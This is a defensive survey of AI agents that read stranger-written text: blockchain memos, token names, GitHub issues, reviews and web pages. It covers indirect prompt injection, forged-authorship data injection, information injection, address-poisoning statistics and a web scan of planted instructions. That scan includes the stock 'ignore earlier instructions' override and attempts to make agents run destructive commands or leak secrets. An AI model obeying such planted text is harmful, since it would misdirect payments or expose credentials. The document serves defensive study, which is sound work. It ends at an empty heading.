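# AI agents that read text anyone can write: blockchain data, public issue trackers, reviews and posts

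## Open fields and how their text reaches an agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer, for example by sending a payment, running code or posting a comment. Many agents have to read data that strangers write. A public blockchain, a shared ledger of payments that no single company runs, lets anyone attach a note to a transfer or issue a token under any name. Open-source software projects take bug reports from the public, shops publish reviews, and social networks carry replies from anyone with an account. A permissionless system is one that anyone can take part in and write to without prior approval. An open field is a place in a data record whose text any outsider can set, such as a payment memo, token name, issue title or review.

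An outsider can use such a field to steer an agent that reads it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, an attack through content the agent reads rather than through what its user types. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* relays an early hypothetical example from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in which a bank gives its customers an AI assistant and an attacker sends a customer a transaction request whose reference line hides text meant for the assistant. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that Robinhood now lets customers connect outside AI agents that trade shares for them, and that two other brokers have followed. To work out which defences still work when every input may be hostile, developers of such agents first need to know how a stranger's text gets into the agent's next decision.

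### From a request to an action

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that most agents share. The developer writes standing instructions and a description of each tool, and the user types a request. The agent's software joins these into the context, which is all the text the model receives for its next step. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as "fetch this page". Ordinary code carries out the call and appends the result to the context. The model then runs again on the longer text, and the cycle repeats until it returns an answer.

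When a user asks an agent to summarise a product's reviews, the model first calls the page-reading tool. The tool reduces the page to a list of its texts and buttons, each with an identifier, and this list goes into the model's context. If more reviews sit behind a "next page" button, the model returns a command to click the item with that identifier, and the agent clicks the real button. The same tool can also click the page's "buy now" button, and the model now chooses its next click from a context that contains both the user's request and reviews written by strangers.

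### Why nothing separates commands from data

Older software had a similar problem. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and attackers used to type SQL into web form fields meant for names. Programmers mostly solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and pass the visitor's text separately, so that the database can never run that text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an NCSC article by David C from December 2025, argues that language models offer no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no separate slots for commands and data.

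Developers often label outside text, set it off with special punctuation, or add a warning not to obey it. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a test suite for agents, points out that these markings are often just more prose in the prompt, which the model receives as text like everything else. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls them useful engineering but says they create no hard security boundary. Choi and colleagues give one reason why fixes designed for conventional parsers work poorly for models. A parser recognises punctuation only when it is exactly right, so neutralising stray marks in a stranger's text is enough to protect the parser. A model interprets punctuation by likelihood, so it may treat as structure what a parser would read as plain text.

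Training can make it rare for a model to obey planted commands, and experiments can measure how rare, but nothing guarantees that it never will. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem, including how to define that separation, and describes most current methods as best-effort heuristics. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. The *Lifecycle* survey is more hopeful and sketches models with typed regions of context, in which text marked as data could inform an answer without changing the goal. Such models are still being researched, so it seems safer for anyone deploying an agent today to assume that David C is right.

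He therefore advises designers to treat the model as a "confusable deputy", a component that an outsider may manipulate into misusing its privileges. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule would severely restrict agents on permissionless systems. An agent that has just read a stranger's memo would lose all rights over the wallet, because the stranger has none.

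### Keys, credentials and what they open

How much someone can achieve by planting text depends on what the agent holds, and on a blockchain what matters is whether it holds a private key. The Ethereum project's page *Ethereum accounts* explains that each account controlled by a person has a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and an address, a 42-character string that others use to pay it. To move funds, the owner signs the transaction with the private key, and anyone can check from the signature that the key's holder approved it. A wallet is the application that manages keys and produces signatures. Accounts are free to create, so one person can have thousands.

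Once the network has confirmed a transfer, it is permanent. No central body owns Ethereum, and according to its *Frequently asked questions*, no one can reverse a payment sent to the wrong address. Usually, the sender can only ask the recipient to return the money. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts this with an ordinary web service, where a mistaken request tends to do little harm and the access key allows only a limited set of actions. A blockchain key works more like cash, because whoever can sign with it controls the funds.

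Algithami's survey covers 317 works, selected from 3,270 records, and classifies systems by how much authority the agent has. Agents at the lowest level only read and analyse. Those at higher levels simulate or draft a transaction, execute under delegated powers, sign on their own, or work together in groups. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security and privacy in blockchain agents, divides the field by what the user gives the agent: a question ("how much ETH do I hold?"), an instruction (swap one asset for another) or a goal (get the best return on a portfolio). Agents that pursue goals were largely experimental when the survey was written.

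Either scale works as a rough measure of exposure. Planted text can make a read-only agent give a wrong answer, but a person still has to act on it. If the agent signs transactions by itself, the same error results in a payment that no person has approved.

GitHub is a site where developers keep code in repositories, each holding a project's files and their history. An issue is an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests. Many repositories also run automated workflows, which GitHub (2023) defines as programs that start when a certain event occurs in the repository. A new issue can be such an event. Workflows often need credentials, which are a software project's equivalent of a private key. According to the documentation for CodeQL, GitHub's code-scanning tool, an attacker who gets code into a workflow may obtain any secrets the workflow uses, along with a temporary token that may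 have permission to change the repository. An agent running inside a workflow could expose these credentials to anyone who can open an issue.

GitHub's *Script injections* lists values that developers should treat as untrusted, including issue titles and bodies, and tells developers to keep them away from any place where a machine might interpret them as code. This is manageable in a conventional workflow because the programmer knows where those places are. The advice can't be applied to an agent that triages issues, because the agent has to read each issue and interprets whatever is in its context.

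### What a system verifies and what an author merely wrote

Records from open systems combine content the system has checked or produced, such as which key signed a transaction or which account posted a comment, with whatever the author typed. Choi and colleagues apply this distinction to an email, where the mail service generates the sender field and message identifier, and the writer supplies the subject and body. In a GitHub comment, the site provides the author's name and role, while the author writes the text.

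The Solana blockchain lets users attach memos to payments. According to Solana Program's *Memo*, the program that handles them checks that each memo is valid text and that any accounts named as signers did sign. It does not check whether the memo is true, so a memo reading "refund for order 12" proves only that someone wrote those words. Readers can easily assume that the network has checked more than this, because blockchain records look more official than email.

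Tokens are worse because their author can control the numbers as well as the text. An Ethereum token is a small program, called a smart contract, that can supply its own name and symbol as free text under Ethereum's token standard. *How to identify scam tokens*, a guide from the Ethereum project, warns that anyone can deploy a contract with the name and symbol of a well-known token. The contract also keeps the list of balances and produces the transfer records, so its author can make both show anything. The guide's example is wARB, a fake version of the organisation Arbitrum's token, ARB. About 16 per cent of wARB appeared to belong to the address that had deployed the real ARB. Although that address was genuine, the reported holding meant nothing. Only the contract's own address can't be copied, so a reader can rely on the amount shown in a token transfer only after confirming which contract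 produced the record.

Even a verified fact may not be enough for the task. A signature shows which key was used, but not whose key it is or whether that person is honest.

### Who can write, and who cleans up

Writing to these fields is cheap. Solana's base fee is 0.000005 SOL, the network's currency, so when one SOL costs $100, a dollar covers the base fee for about 2,000 transactions. Solana's *Payment with Memo* recommends memos for invoice numbers and notes that the network records them permanently. According to GitHub's *Creating an issue*, anyone with read access to a repository can open an issue, which in a public repository includes anyone with an account.

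The systems differ in how text can be removed or kept out. On GitHub, only a repository's owner or administrators can delete an issue (*Deleting an issue*), and in repositories that belong to organisations, an owner must first enable deletion (*Allowing people to delete issues in your organization*). Since June 2026, maintainers have also been able to close the issue tracker to everyone without write access (*Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026). Issue titles are then no longer an open field, but the project also stops receiving bug reports from strangers. A blockchain has no equivalent setting for keeping strangers out.

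Companies that display or resell blockchain data filter it. Since January 2024, Etherscan, a website for browsing Ethereum, has hidden transfers of tokens with a poor reputation by default. Its *Other Attributes Reference* lists the labels it gives to tokens, from "Ok" to "Spam" and "BrandInfringement". These protections help people who use the website, but agents more often get data through a programming interface, where the defaults differ. Dune's *Spam Filtering* describes a filter that developers must ask for in each request. Zerion, another data provider, always removes spam collectibles but gives developers a setting for ordinary tokens. Dune's criteria cover whether a token looks legitimate and trades at all. A filter for worthless tokens is not designed to detect hostile text, though it may catch some by accident.

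| Open field | Who can write | What it costs | Can anyone remove it? | Who filters it | What a typical agent reading it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain memo | Anyone who sends a transaction | A fraction of a cent at Solana's base fee | No | Nobody on the network; sometimes the data provider | Match payments to invoices; in some set-ups, send money |
| Token name and metadata | Anyone who deploys a token contract | A network fee for deployment | No central authority can | Explorers such as Etherscan; data providers, sometimes only on request | Report balances, swap tokens |
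| Payment history | Anyone who pays the address, or whose token contract produces a record naming it | A network fee | No | Explorers, wallets and data providers, which hide entries without deleting them | Look up an earlier recipient and pay again |
| Issue title and comment | On a public repository, anyone with an account, unless maintainers restrict it | Nothing | Yes: owners and administrators can delete issues | Maintainers | Run commands, change code, merge contributions, use a workflow's credentials |
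| Product review | Account holders; some shops require a purchase | Nothing, or the price of the product | Yes: the shop | The shop | Summarise, click, buy |
| Social media reply | Anyone with an account | Usually nothing | Yes: the author or the platform | The platform | Reply, post, trade on the news |
| Web page | Anyone who can publish a site | Little or nothing | Only the site's owner or host | Search engines, by ranking | Answer questions, click, fill in forms |

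Nobody can remove text from a blockchain or reverse the payments made there. A platform can take down reviews and posts, but this does not undo anything an agent has already done after reading them.

### Three ways planted text does harm

In instruction injection, the model takes planted text as a command. Choi and colleagues put this in a formula. Write *I* for the instructions in the context, *T* for the trusted data, *U* for the untrusted data and *A* for the attacker's text, which always enters as part of *U*. Instruction injection has succeeded when

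LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*),

that is, when the model's output is nearly what it would have been had the attacker's text stood among the instructions. The agent drops the user's task and does the attacker's.

Agent data injection is planting text that the agent mistakes for trusted record data, such as the name of a comment's author. The planted text moves to a different place:

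LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*).

Here the agent keeps doing what the user asked. For example, a developer tells a coding agent to apply the fix that the project's maintainer recommended, and the agent applies a stranger's fix because the model mistook the stranger for the maintainer. Choi and colleagues got this to work against several commercial agents, in demonstrations with no victims.

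Information injection plants a false claim that the agent takes as evidence, with no command in it. The model correctly treats the text as a news item or a post, and acts on it because its job is to act on news. Wang and Saxena, who study trading agents, write the agent as a function π of market data *m* and text *x*. They count an attack as successful when adding the attacker's text *A* makes π(*m*, *x* + *A*) differ from π(*m*, *x*) in the action or the number of shares. A true report would also meet that test. They argue that a defender who looks only at content cannot tell a fabricated report of a chief executive's arrest from a real one in the same form. The defender needs to know the report's source or use the agent's own market position.

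The terms are not quite settled. Wang and Saxena use "prompt injection" only for planted commands and treat information injection separately, while the broad sense of "indirect prompt injection" covers both, since it means an attack through anything the agent reads. The distinction matters more than the labels because each attack needs a different fix. Perfectly separating instructions from data would end instruction injection but leave an agent open to forged authorship. Separating trusted from untrusted data as well would deal with the forgeries, but the agent could still believe a lie.

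The attacker considered here can write to open fields but has not stolen any keys or broken into any server, and cannot change the agent's code, its standing instructions or the user's request. The tools and websites work as intended. Wang and Saxena assume a person with a public account who does not know which model the agent uses. Choi and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who knows the format in which the agent receives its data. It is sensible to judge a defence against the stronger attacker, because formats leak. Both attackers are far weaker than the hackers who, in April 2013, took over a trusted account, the Associated Press's Twitter feed, and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 index lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes.

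### Paying a supplier

Suppose a small company tells its agent to pay a supplier's June invoice in a dollar-backed token. The agent fetches the emailed invoice and then the company's payment history on the blockchain, to see where earlier payments went.

The mail service supplies the email's sender field and message identifier. The author writes everything else, including the subject, the invoice number, the amount due, and the payment address. That address may be correct, but it is only a claim. The body of this one message might contain any of the three kinds of harm: an order to pay someone else, a polite but false notice that the supplier has changed accounts, or text that the model misreads as a second email from a sender it should trust.

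The payment history needs more care because only some of its fields are verified. The network has verified which key signed each transaction and, if the payment was in the network's own currency, the amount. For a token payment, the address of the token's contract is reliable, but the name and symbol beside it are author-written, and the amount is only as reliable as the contract that reported it. A memo saying "invoice, May" is author-written, even where the record correctly shows who signed it. The recipient's address is verified, but it shows only where the money went, not whether the address belongs to the supplier.

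Anyone can also add an entry to the company's transaction history by sending the company a tiny amount, so an agent that searches the history for "the address we paid last time" is relying on a list that strangers may have added to. Address poisoning is the practice of placing a look-alike address in someone's history in the hope that it will be used for a later payment. It catches people as well as software.

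So the agent could check every signature in the history and still not know which address belongs to the supplier, because the blockchain does not record that. The company has to supply the address from a record that outsiders cannot write to, such as an allowlist, which is a fixed list of permitted recipients that ordinary code enforces whatever the model concludes. It has to do this before the agent signs, because nobody can reverse the payment afterwards.

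## Measurements on blockchains: address poisoning, spam transfers and memos

Strangers add very large numbers of entries to other people's payment histories. A blockchain records an attacker's failures as well as successes, so researchers can measure address poisoning more completely than most kinds of fraud. In *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025) searched records from July 2022 to June 2024 on Ethereum and on BNB Smart Chain (BSC), a cheaper network built to the same design. They found about 270 million real attack attempts aimed at 17 million addresses. Targets paid the attacker in 6,633 cases and lost at least $83.8 million in total.

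### What counts as an attempt

The attempts took three forms. In a tiny transfer, the attacker sends the target a very small amount of a real token from a look-alike address. In a zero-value transfer, the attacker gets a real token's contract to record a transfer of zero tokens from the target to the look-alike address. In a counterfeit token transfer, the attacker uses their own token contract to record a transfer from the target to the look-alike address, with the same amount as a recent genuine payment.

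Zero-value transfers made up 55 per cent of attempts, counterfeit tokens 44 per cent and tiny transfers under 2 per cent. The first two types, together more than 98 per cent of attempts, appear in the transaction history as payments sent by the target. Anyone who trusts an address because "we have paid it before" is relying on the kind of record that these attempts fake.

Tsuchiya and colleagues searched for poisoning attempts by starting from genuine payments in the main stablecoins, tokens pegged to the dollar. They checked transfers involving the payer for about 20 minutes after each payment. They counted a transfer as an attempt if it introduced an address that matched the true recipient's in at least seven characters, counted across the start and end of the address. They counted a theft only when the genuine payment, the poisoning transfer and a payment to the look-alike address came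 in that order.

The detection method seems reliable. An account would have to transact with about 19,000 others before the probability of a chance match reached 50 per cent. The detector missed 2.8 per cent of the look-alike addresses in another team's labelled data and flagged no legitimate ones. Two of the researchers checked the 30 largest thefts on each chain by hand and found no mistakes.

If anything, the total is too low, because it covers only stablecoins. In May 2024 someone sent 1,155 WBTC (a token that tracks bitcoin), worth about $70 million, to a look-alike address. According to *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the victim first sent a small payment to the right address, possibly as a test. That payment showed the attacker which address to imitate. Within minutes the attacker had placed a look-alike in the victim's transaction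 history, and about an hour later the victim sent the WBTC to it. The attacker later returned the money, according to a press report that Tsuchiya and colleagues cite.

### Why one success in 40,700 pays

An attempt is worth making when

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *L* the average loss when it succeeds and *c* the cost of one attempt. Dividing the totals that Tsuchiya and colleagues report gives these values:

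| | Ethereum | BSC | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 17.4 million | 252.7 million | 270.1 million |
| Successful thefts | 1,738 | 4,895 | 6,633 |
| Total lost | $79.3 million | $4.5 million | $83.8 million |
| Attempts per success | 10,000 | 51,600 | 40,700 |
| Average loss per success | $45,700 | $920 | $12,600 |
| Loss per attempt | $4.57 | 1.8 cents | 31 cents |
| Attacker's cost per attempt | about $1 | about 1 cent | |

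The combined figure of 31 cents describes neither chain well. On Ethereum, an attacker spent about $10,000 on attempts for each success, which brought in $45,700 on average. On BSC, an attacker spent about $520 per success and took in about $920. Because each attempt on BSC cost a hundredth as much, attackers there could still profit with a fifth of the success rate and a fiftieth of the takings per success.

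These averages depend on a few very large thefts. The median theft on Ethereum was about $2,200, which would not cover the $10,000. The largest was $20 million, but the attacker could not move it because Tether, which issues the token, blocked the address within an hour. Without that theft, victims on Ethereum still lost $3.42 per attempt. An attacker therefore has to make enough attempts to reach the occasional rich and careless payer. The eight largest groups on Ethereum spent $15.3 million, mostly on transaction fees, and received $70.7 million, while some small groups lost money.

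The risk is higher per target than per attempt, because each targeted address on Ethereum received 13 attempts on average. About one in 890 targeted addresses lost money. Attackers favour accounts with high balances and large transfers, and accounts that make more payments tend to receive more attempts (a rank correlation of 0.7). An agent that pays bills all day would therefore be a likely target.

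Dau and colleagues studied a longer period, November 2022 to May 2025, and covered ether (Ethereum's own currency) and 100 tokens. They found 56.4 million attempts on Ethereum and 4,209 thefts worth $166 million. About one attempt in 13,400 succeeded, and the average stolen per attempt was $2.95. More than half of the $166 million comes from the WBTC theft and the frozen $20 million, so attackers kept far less than the total. The success rate is close to the earlier one, and two teams using different detectors are unlikely to have both made a large error in the same direction.

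Dau and colleagues mainly study who pays for the poisoning attempts and where the proceeds go. They found 51,414 addresses that funded or coordinated poisoning, most of them only once or twice. Many of the busier addresses followed the same patterns. A set of 1,699 created contracts with identical code and always offered the same tip to the network, which suggests a single operator using automated tools. The researchers traced $38.1 million of the proceeds into Tornado Cash, a service that pools deposits so that outsiders can't easily match them to withdrawals, and $18.1 million into other services.

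A blocklist can't keep up with operations like these, because each address can be added only after somebody has spotted it, and Tsuchiya and colleagues counted 50 million look-alike addresses in two years. A list of known good addresses is short and doesn't depend on what attackers do.

### After Ethereum's fee cut

Before December 2025, poisoning made up little of Ethereum's traffic. *There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2026) classifies a transaction that runs contract code as spam, regardless of intent, if removing it would change nothing on the blockchain except the fees paid. The paper reports 22.8 million spam transactions out of 837 million transactions on Ethereum from September 2023 to July 2025. About 3.8 million of the spam transactions, or 16 per cent, were address poisoning.

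The study's abstract says that poisoning accounts for 53 per cent of the spam transactions that did not fail. That figure appears to come from dividing all poisoning transactions, including failed ones, by successful spam transactions alone. Counting only successful transactions in both groups gives 39 per cent. The study also excludes tiny transfers because they do move money, and one transaction can contain dozens of poisoning entries.

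Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade on 3 December 2025 raised the capacity of each block from 36 to 60 million units of gas, the measure of work that users pay for (*Transaction Costs and Speed in the Ethereum Ecosystem* (2026)). Fees fell about sixfold, according to a study by the independent researcher Andrey Sergeenkov (described in The Defiant's *Fusaka Upgrade Fuels Record Address Poisoning on Ethereum*). By May 2026 a basic transfer cost from under a cent to a few cents (*Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026)).

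The counts of what followed come mostly from companies that sell or display blockchain data, and they measure "dust", meaning very small transfers of any kind:

- Etherscan's *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum* compares the 90 days before and after the upgrade. Transfers of less than a cent in USDT, the largest stablecoin, rose from 4.2 million to 29.9 million, while larger stablecoin transfers stayed fairly level. Etherscan warns that some dust is legitimate, but considers much of it likely to be poisoning.
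- Coin Metrics' *Ethereum’s Post Fusaka Activity Surge* estimates that stablecoin dust went from 3–5 per cent of Ethereum's transactions to 10–15 per cent. One sender made nearly 3 million such transfers, worth about $5,175 altogether.
- Whale Alert's *Fusaka cuts Ethereum gas ~6x, triggers surge in address-poisoning (dust) attacks* (2026), an automated summary and the weakest of these sources, gives a rise from about 30,000 dust transactions a day to 167,000. It puts losses at over $63 million in two months, against $4.9 million in a comparable earlier period.

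A single theft of $50 million accounts for most of that last jump. Without it, losses rose a little under threefold while dust transactions rose more than fivefold. Each attempt therefore brought in about half as much as before, but it also cost about a sixth as much. The formula predicts this pattern, because cheaper attempts make it profitable to poison accounts that weren't worth poisoning before. At $1 an attempt, attackers on Ethereum broke even if about one attempt in 45,700 succeeded. At a sixth of that price, they break even at one in 274,000, if the average theft stays the same size.

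*Bitcoin Address Poisoning Attacks* estimates that one Bitcoin campaign cost about $25,000 in total, and considers such campaigns feasible only when fees are low. One proposal for Ethereum, *Solving Spam, State Bloat, and Fee Volatility with a Single Parameter*, would set a minimum fee to stop nearly free spam. A minimum fee would deter the least profitable poisoning attempts. However, it would have to exceed $4 per transfer to make the average attempt from 2022–2024 unprofitable, and honest users would pay it too.

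### What wallets and explorers hide

In December 2024 Tsuchiya and colleagues poisoned an account of their own, and in early January 2025 they checked what popular services displayed. The wallets Trust Wallet and Phantom hid zero-value and counterfeit transfers but showed tiny ones, while the MetaMask wallet showed no token history. None of the three still offered a list of recently used addresses when the user started a payment, so the researchers suspect that victims now copy addresses from explorers such as Etherscan.

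Three of the four explorers tested hid zero-value transfers by default, but most failed to catch tiny ones. Software can easily detect a zero value, but a tiny transfer of real money looks much like any other small payment. That may be why tiny transfers, the rarest kind in the two-year study, are so common in the counts since the fee cut. Etherscan improved within days and caught all three kinds by 13 January. It now also labels look-alike addresses and warns users who copy a suspicious one. In Protos' *Ethereum address poisoning spike, ‘wallets aren’t ready’ says researcher*, Sergeenkov complains that the network keeps growing regardless.

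Fixes deeper in the system have conflicted with other users' needs. Token contracts could refuse zero-value transfers that the owner has not approved, but developers rejected this change because existing programs rely on such transfers. Readable names could replace long addresses, but people imitate names too, and a study that Tsuchiya and colleagues cite found over 26,000 imitations. Pahari and colleagues suggest that the network could filter out transactions that change nothing. This would also stop people from using such transactions to send messages, and it would let tiny transfers through.

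An agent that reads the raw data still gets every entry that these services hide.

### Text in memos and token descriptions

Address-poisoning entries contain almost no prose. The best source on messages is *Talking Transactions* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which collected the text that people attached to Ethereum transfers between personal accounts from July 2015 to February 2024. It found 867,140 transactions with meaningful content. Of these, 422,387 contained ordinary language, nearly all of it English, but only 60,847 of those messages were distinct.

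The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the messages into 48 subtopics. Among the English ones, 184,378 transactions contained requests for money or for the return of lost funds, 56,367 contained promotions for projects, and 13,330 contained warnings about scams. Only 126 contained disguised links to scams, phishing or adult sites. Chinese messages were more often declarations of love, diary entries or copyright claims. After a thief stole more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, the thief's address received more than 4,100 messages, some from angry victims and some from bystanders asking for a share.

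All of this text is addressed to people. None of the 48 subtopics covers text written for an AI agent, and there appears to be no published count of such text on any blockchain, so its frequency is unknown. The data of Xiong and colleagues also end too early to show any recent rise. Their method does show how ordinary it has become for language models to read text from strangers. They used one to read hundreds of thousands of memos, though it only labelled them and did not control a wallet.

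Pahari and colleagues found 39,879 inscriptions on Ethereum in 23 months, and far fewer on two cheaper networks built on top of it. Inscriptions are structured notes that outside programs read to work out who owns certain collectibles and tokens. This is the closest thing to a count of text written for machines, but conventional software reads these notes by fixed rules, so the number doesn't measure attempts to steer a language model.

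There is even less data on token descriptions. *SoK: On the Security of Non-Fungible Tokens* (2023) describes spam NFTs, unique collectible tokens sent unsolicited to many accounts, whose descriptions lure owners to a phishing link. It names an example, a collection called Lets Walk, but doesn't give the total number of spam NFTs. The detection rules it mentions, from the monitoring service Forta, use signs such as a false figure for the total supply and the scale of the giveaway, neither of which depends on the text of the description.

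Fees are unlikely to keep hostile text off blockchains. Under the rules set out in *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026), a message of 100 plain characters adds 4,000 units of gas to the 21,000 needed for a simple transfer, an increase of less than a fifth. The next upgrade, due in the last quarter of 2026, would raise the 4,000 to 6,400. Past fees also had little visible effect on how much people wrote. The cost per character fell by about three quarters in 2019, but Xiong and colleagues saw no marked rise in the volume of text until mid-2023. People write memos when they have someone to write to, and agents with money to spend would give attackers a reason to write them.

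### From people who copy to agents that choose

The success rates above come from research on people copying addresses. Blockchain records show which account paid, but not whether a person or a program chose the recipient. None of these studies separates the two, so we can't tell from them how often an agent would pick the wrong address.

Agents that make payments are as exposed to address poisoning as people are, because attackers' software reacts to payments on the public record regardless of who or what made them. Once an agent starts paying suppliers from a busy account, look-alike addresses are likely to appear in its history, often within minutes. Each attempt still costs the attacker little, and lost money is still hard to recover.

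The human error rate does not carry over to agents. Wallets and explorers often shorten addresses to a few characters at each end, so people compare only those characters. An agent usually receives the whole address, and ordinary code can tell two addresses apart with certainty. If the agent leaves the choice to its language model, the result depends on how the model handles long strings and how it interprets "the usual address". Tests of agents given a poisoned address address this question (see "Limits on what an agent may do: tests and deployed use"). There is also no reason to expect the patterns in human mistakes to hold for agents. Among competing look-alikes, people tended to pay the one that arrived first or resembled the real address most, while a program sorts the list however its developer programmed it to.

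Agents' mistakes would also be distributed differently from people's. One success in 10,000 is an average over many people, most of whom were careful or lucky. Thousands of copies of the same agent, with the same model and instructions, could share a weakness. The success rate of attacks on that agent might be close to zero or far above any rate in the table, and an attacker can afford to test it at a few cents per attempt.

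Unlike a person scrolling through a list, code can restrict the history to outgoing payments of more than a trivial amount, made in the genuine token's own contract. None of the three kinds of poisoning transfer meets all those conditions, but a payment already sent to an attacker by mistake does. One victim in the study by Tsuchiya and colleagues sent nearly $2 million to a look-alike address and then another $2 million within ten blocks, about two minutes. After the first payment, the attacker's address would have passed the filter as a genuine earlier recipient.

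The filter also doesn't help when a supplier is new or has changed its address, and looking up the address in public places has its own risks. In *Lost in Blockchain Address Misuse*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues collected addresses and exposed private keys from GitHub and Stack Exchange. They linked more than $574.8 million in losses to misused addresses, including accounts whose private keys were public. An agent can use a cleaned history to notice that an address is unfamiliar, but not as a substitute for an allowlist.

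## Scans of the web: how much text aimed at AI systems has been planted

Nobody appears to have counted text written for AI agents on a blockchain, but several teams have counted it on the ordinary web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count. The team searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some additional sources, and confirmed about 15,400 cases of planted instructions on about 11,700 pages.

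### How the search worked

The main source was Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. The researchers searched about half of its October 2025 edition for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions, such as variations on telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so two reviewers grouped similar matches and checked them, opening pages in a browser where necessary. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. They accepted every match in a page's headers, the technical lines a server sends before the page, which browsers don't display, because such wording serves no purpose in ordinary web protocols.

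Those 12,075 cases were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, across 285 hosts (roughly, websites). The other 3,312 cases came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The researchers searched both directly for the phrases, so these cases add variety but can't be used to estimate how common planted text is.

Much of the text is copied. The cases come from 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95 per cent of the cases. Four of the ten most widespread templates appear on only one host each. Another, an instruction to produce the same output for ever, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the hosts in the study. One unusual header has almost identical figures (1,022 cases on 1,017 hosts), so a single operator or piece of server software may be responsible for most of these cases. The number of people who have written such text is probably far smaller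 than the number of cases.

### Who wrote it

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the Common Crawl cases by author:

| Who wrote the text | Cases | Share of cases | Pages | Hosts | Share of hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site operators | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 | 63% |
| Contributors of hosted content, such as job posts and listings | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 | 9% |
| Users, in comments and posts | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 | 28% |

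Only the last two rows are open fields in the strict sense, and they account for about a fifth of the cases. The first row still matters for an agent that browses freely, because anyone can set up a site, but it matters much less for one that only visits a shop or job board its owner trusts.

Users wrote only 1.8 per cent of the cases, but those cases appeared on 28 per cent of the affected hosts. An operator can add a line to the server's settings and send it with every page, whereas a comment usually appears once. Even among popular websites, job-listing and shopping sites, which carry a lot of text from outsiders, had higher rates of planted text.

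Still, 127 pages out of 1.2 billion is very few. By comparison, Tsuchiya and colleagues counted 270 million address-poisoning attempts on two blockchains in two years. Part of the gap is probably real, since address poisoning has a record of making money. The rest may exist because a blockchain keeps every attempt, while a web scan can miss planted text in several ways.

### Why a keyword search undercounts open fields

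Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that refuse crawlers, so it excludes most social media. It also isn't designed to collect the data that agents fetch through APIs, such as token names and payment memos.

Text in open fields also disappears sooner. When the researchers revisited the cases embedded in page content in January 2026, about a third were gone. They cite deactivated listings, changed forms and removed content as reasons. They call planted text durable because 66 per cent of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained it. But that figure covers only text still online in October 2025, so it excludes anything moderators had deleted by then.

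The phrase list also limits the results, because it covers known wording, mostly misses other languages and can't match disguised text. Khodayari and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound on explicit instructions. They report that 99 per cent of cases try to replace the model's task, and conclude that defenders should look for such overrides first. However, many of the search phrases describe that kind of override, so the figure is weak evidence about text the search didn't find.

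The scan also misses agent data injection and information injection, because a forged author name or a false report of a company's collapse would match none of the 3,963 phrases.

A server can also show planted text only to AI visitors and send everyone else, including Common Crawl, a clean page. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, found 139 sites whose headers record whether the server had classified its visitor as an AI bot. These sites can already tell AI bots from other visitors, though the finding doesn't show that any of them serve bots different text.

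About 70 per cent of the cases were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as headers, code comments and descriptive data for search engines. Including text hidden by page styling, 87 per cent were invisible to visitors. Khodayari and colleagues suggest using invisibility as a warning sign. This makes sense for whole web pages, but the pattern may mislead people defending fields that anyone can write in. A commenter can't set a site's headers and a payment memo has no hidden layer, so hostile text there looks the same as any other entry.

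### What the text is for

Many of the authors are trying to keep AI systems away. One case can have several purposes, so the figures below add up to more than the total:

| Purpose | Cases | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by demanding nonsense output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
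| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and the next two purposes as defensive. The boundary is blurred, because a site owner who tells scrapers to return random numbers may only want them to leave, and the study gives one such instruction as an example of data protection. For detection, some job adverts ask any AI system that drafts an application to include a telltale phrase, so that the employer can spot automated applicants.

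Seriously dangerous texts are rare. In 157 cases the author tried to get an agent to run a destructive command, and in only 13 to obtain secrets such as access keys. Those few tend to target customer-support agents, which may have access to user data and internal systems.

An agent therefore meets instructions from honest strangers as well as hostile ones, and it can't tell whether an author means harm just because the text addresses AI systems. If a job-hunting agent follows an instruction that an employer included to detect AI applicants, it reveals that it is an AI. If it ignores the instruction, it may help its user evade a rule the employer is entitled to set.

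### How often models obeyed it

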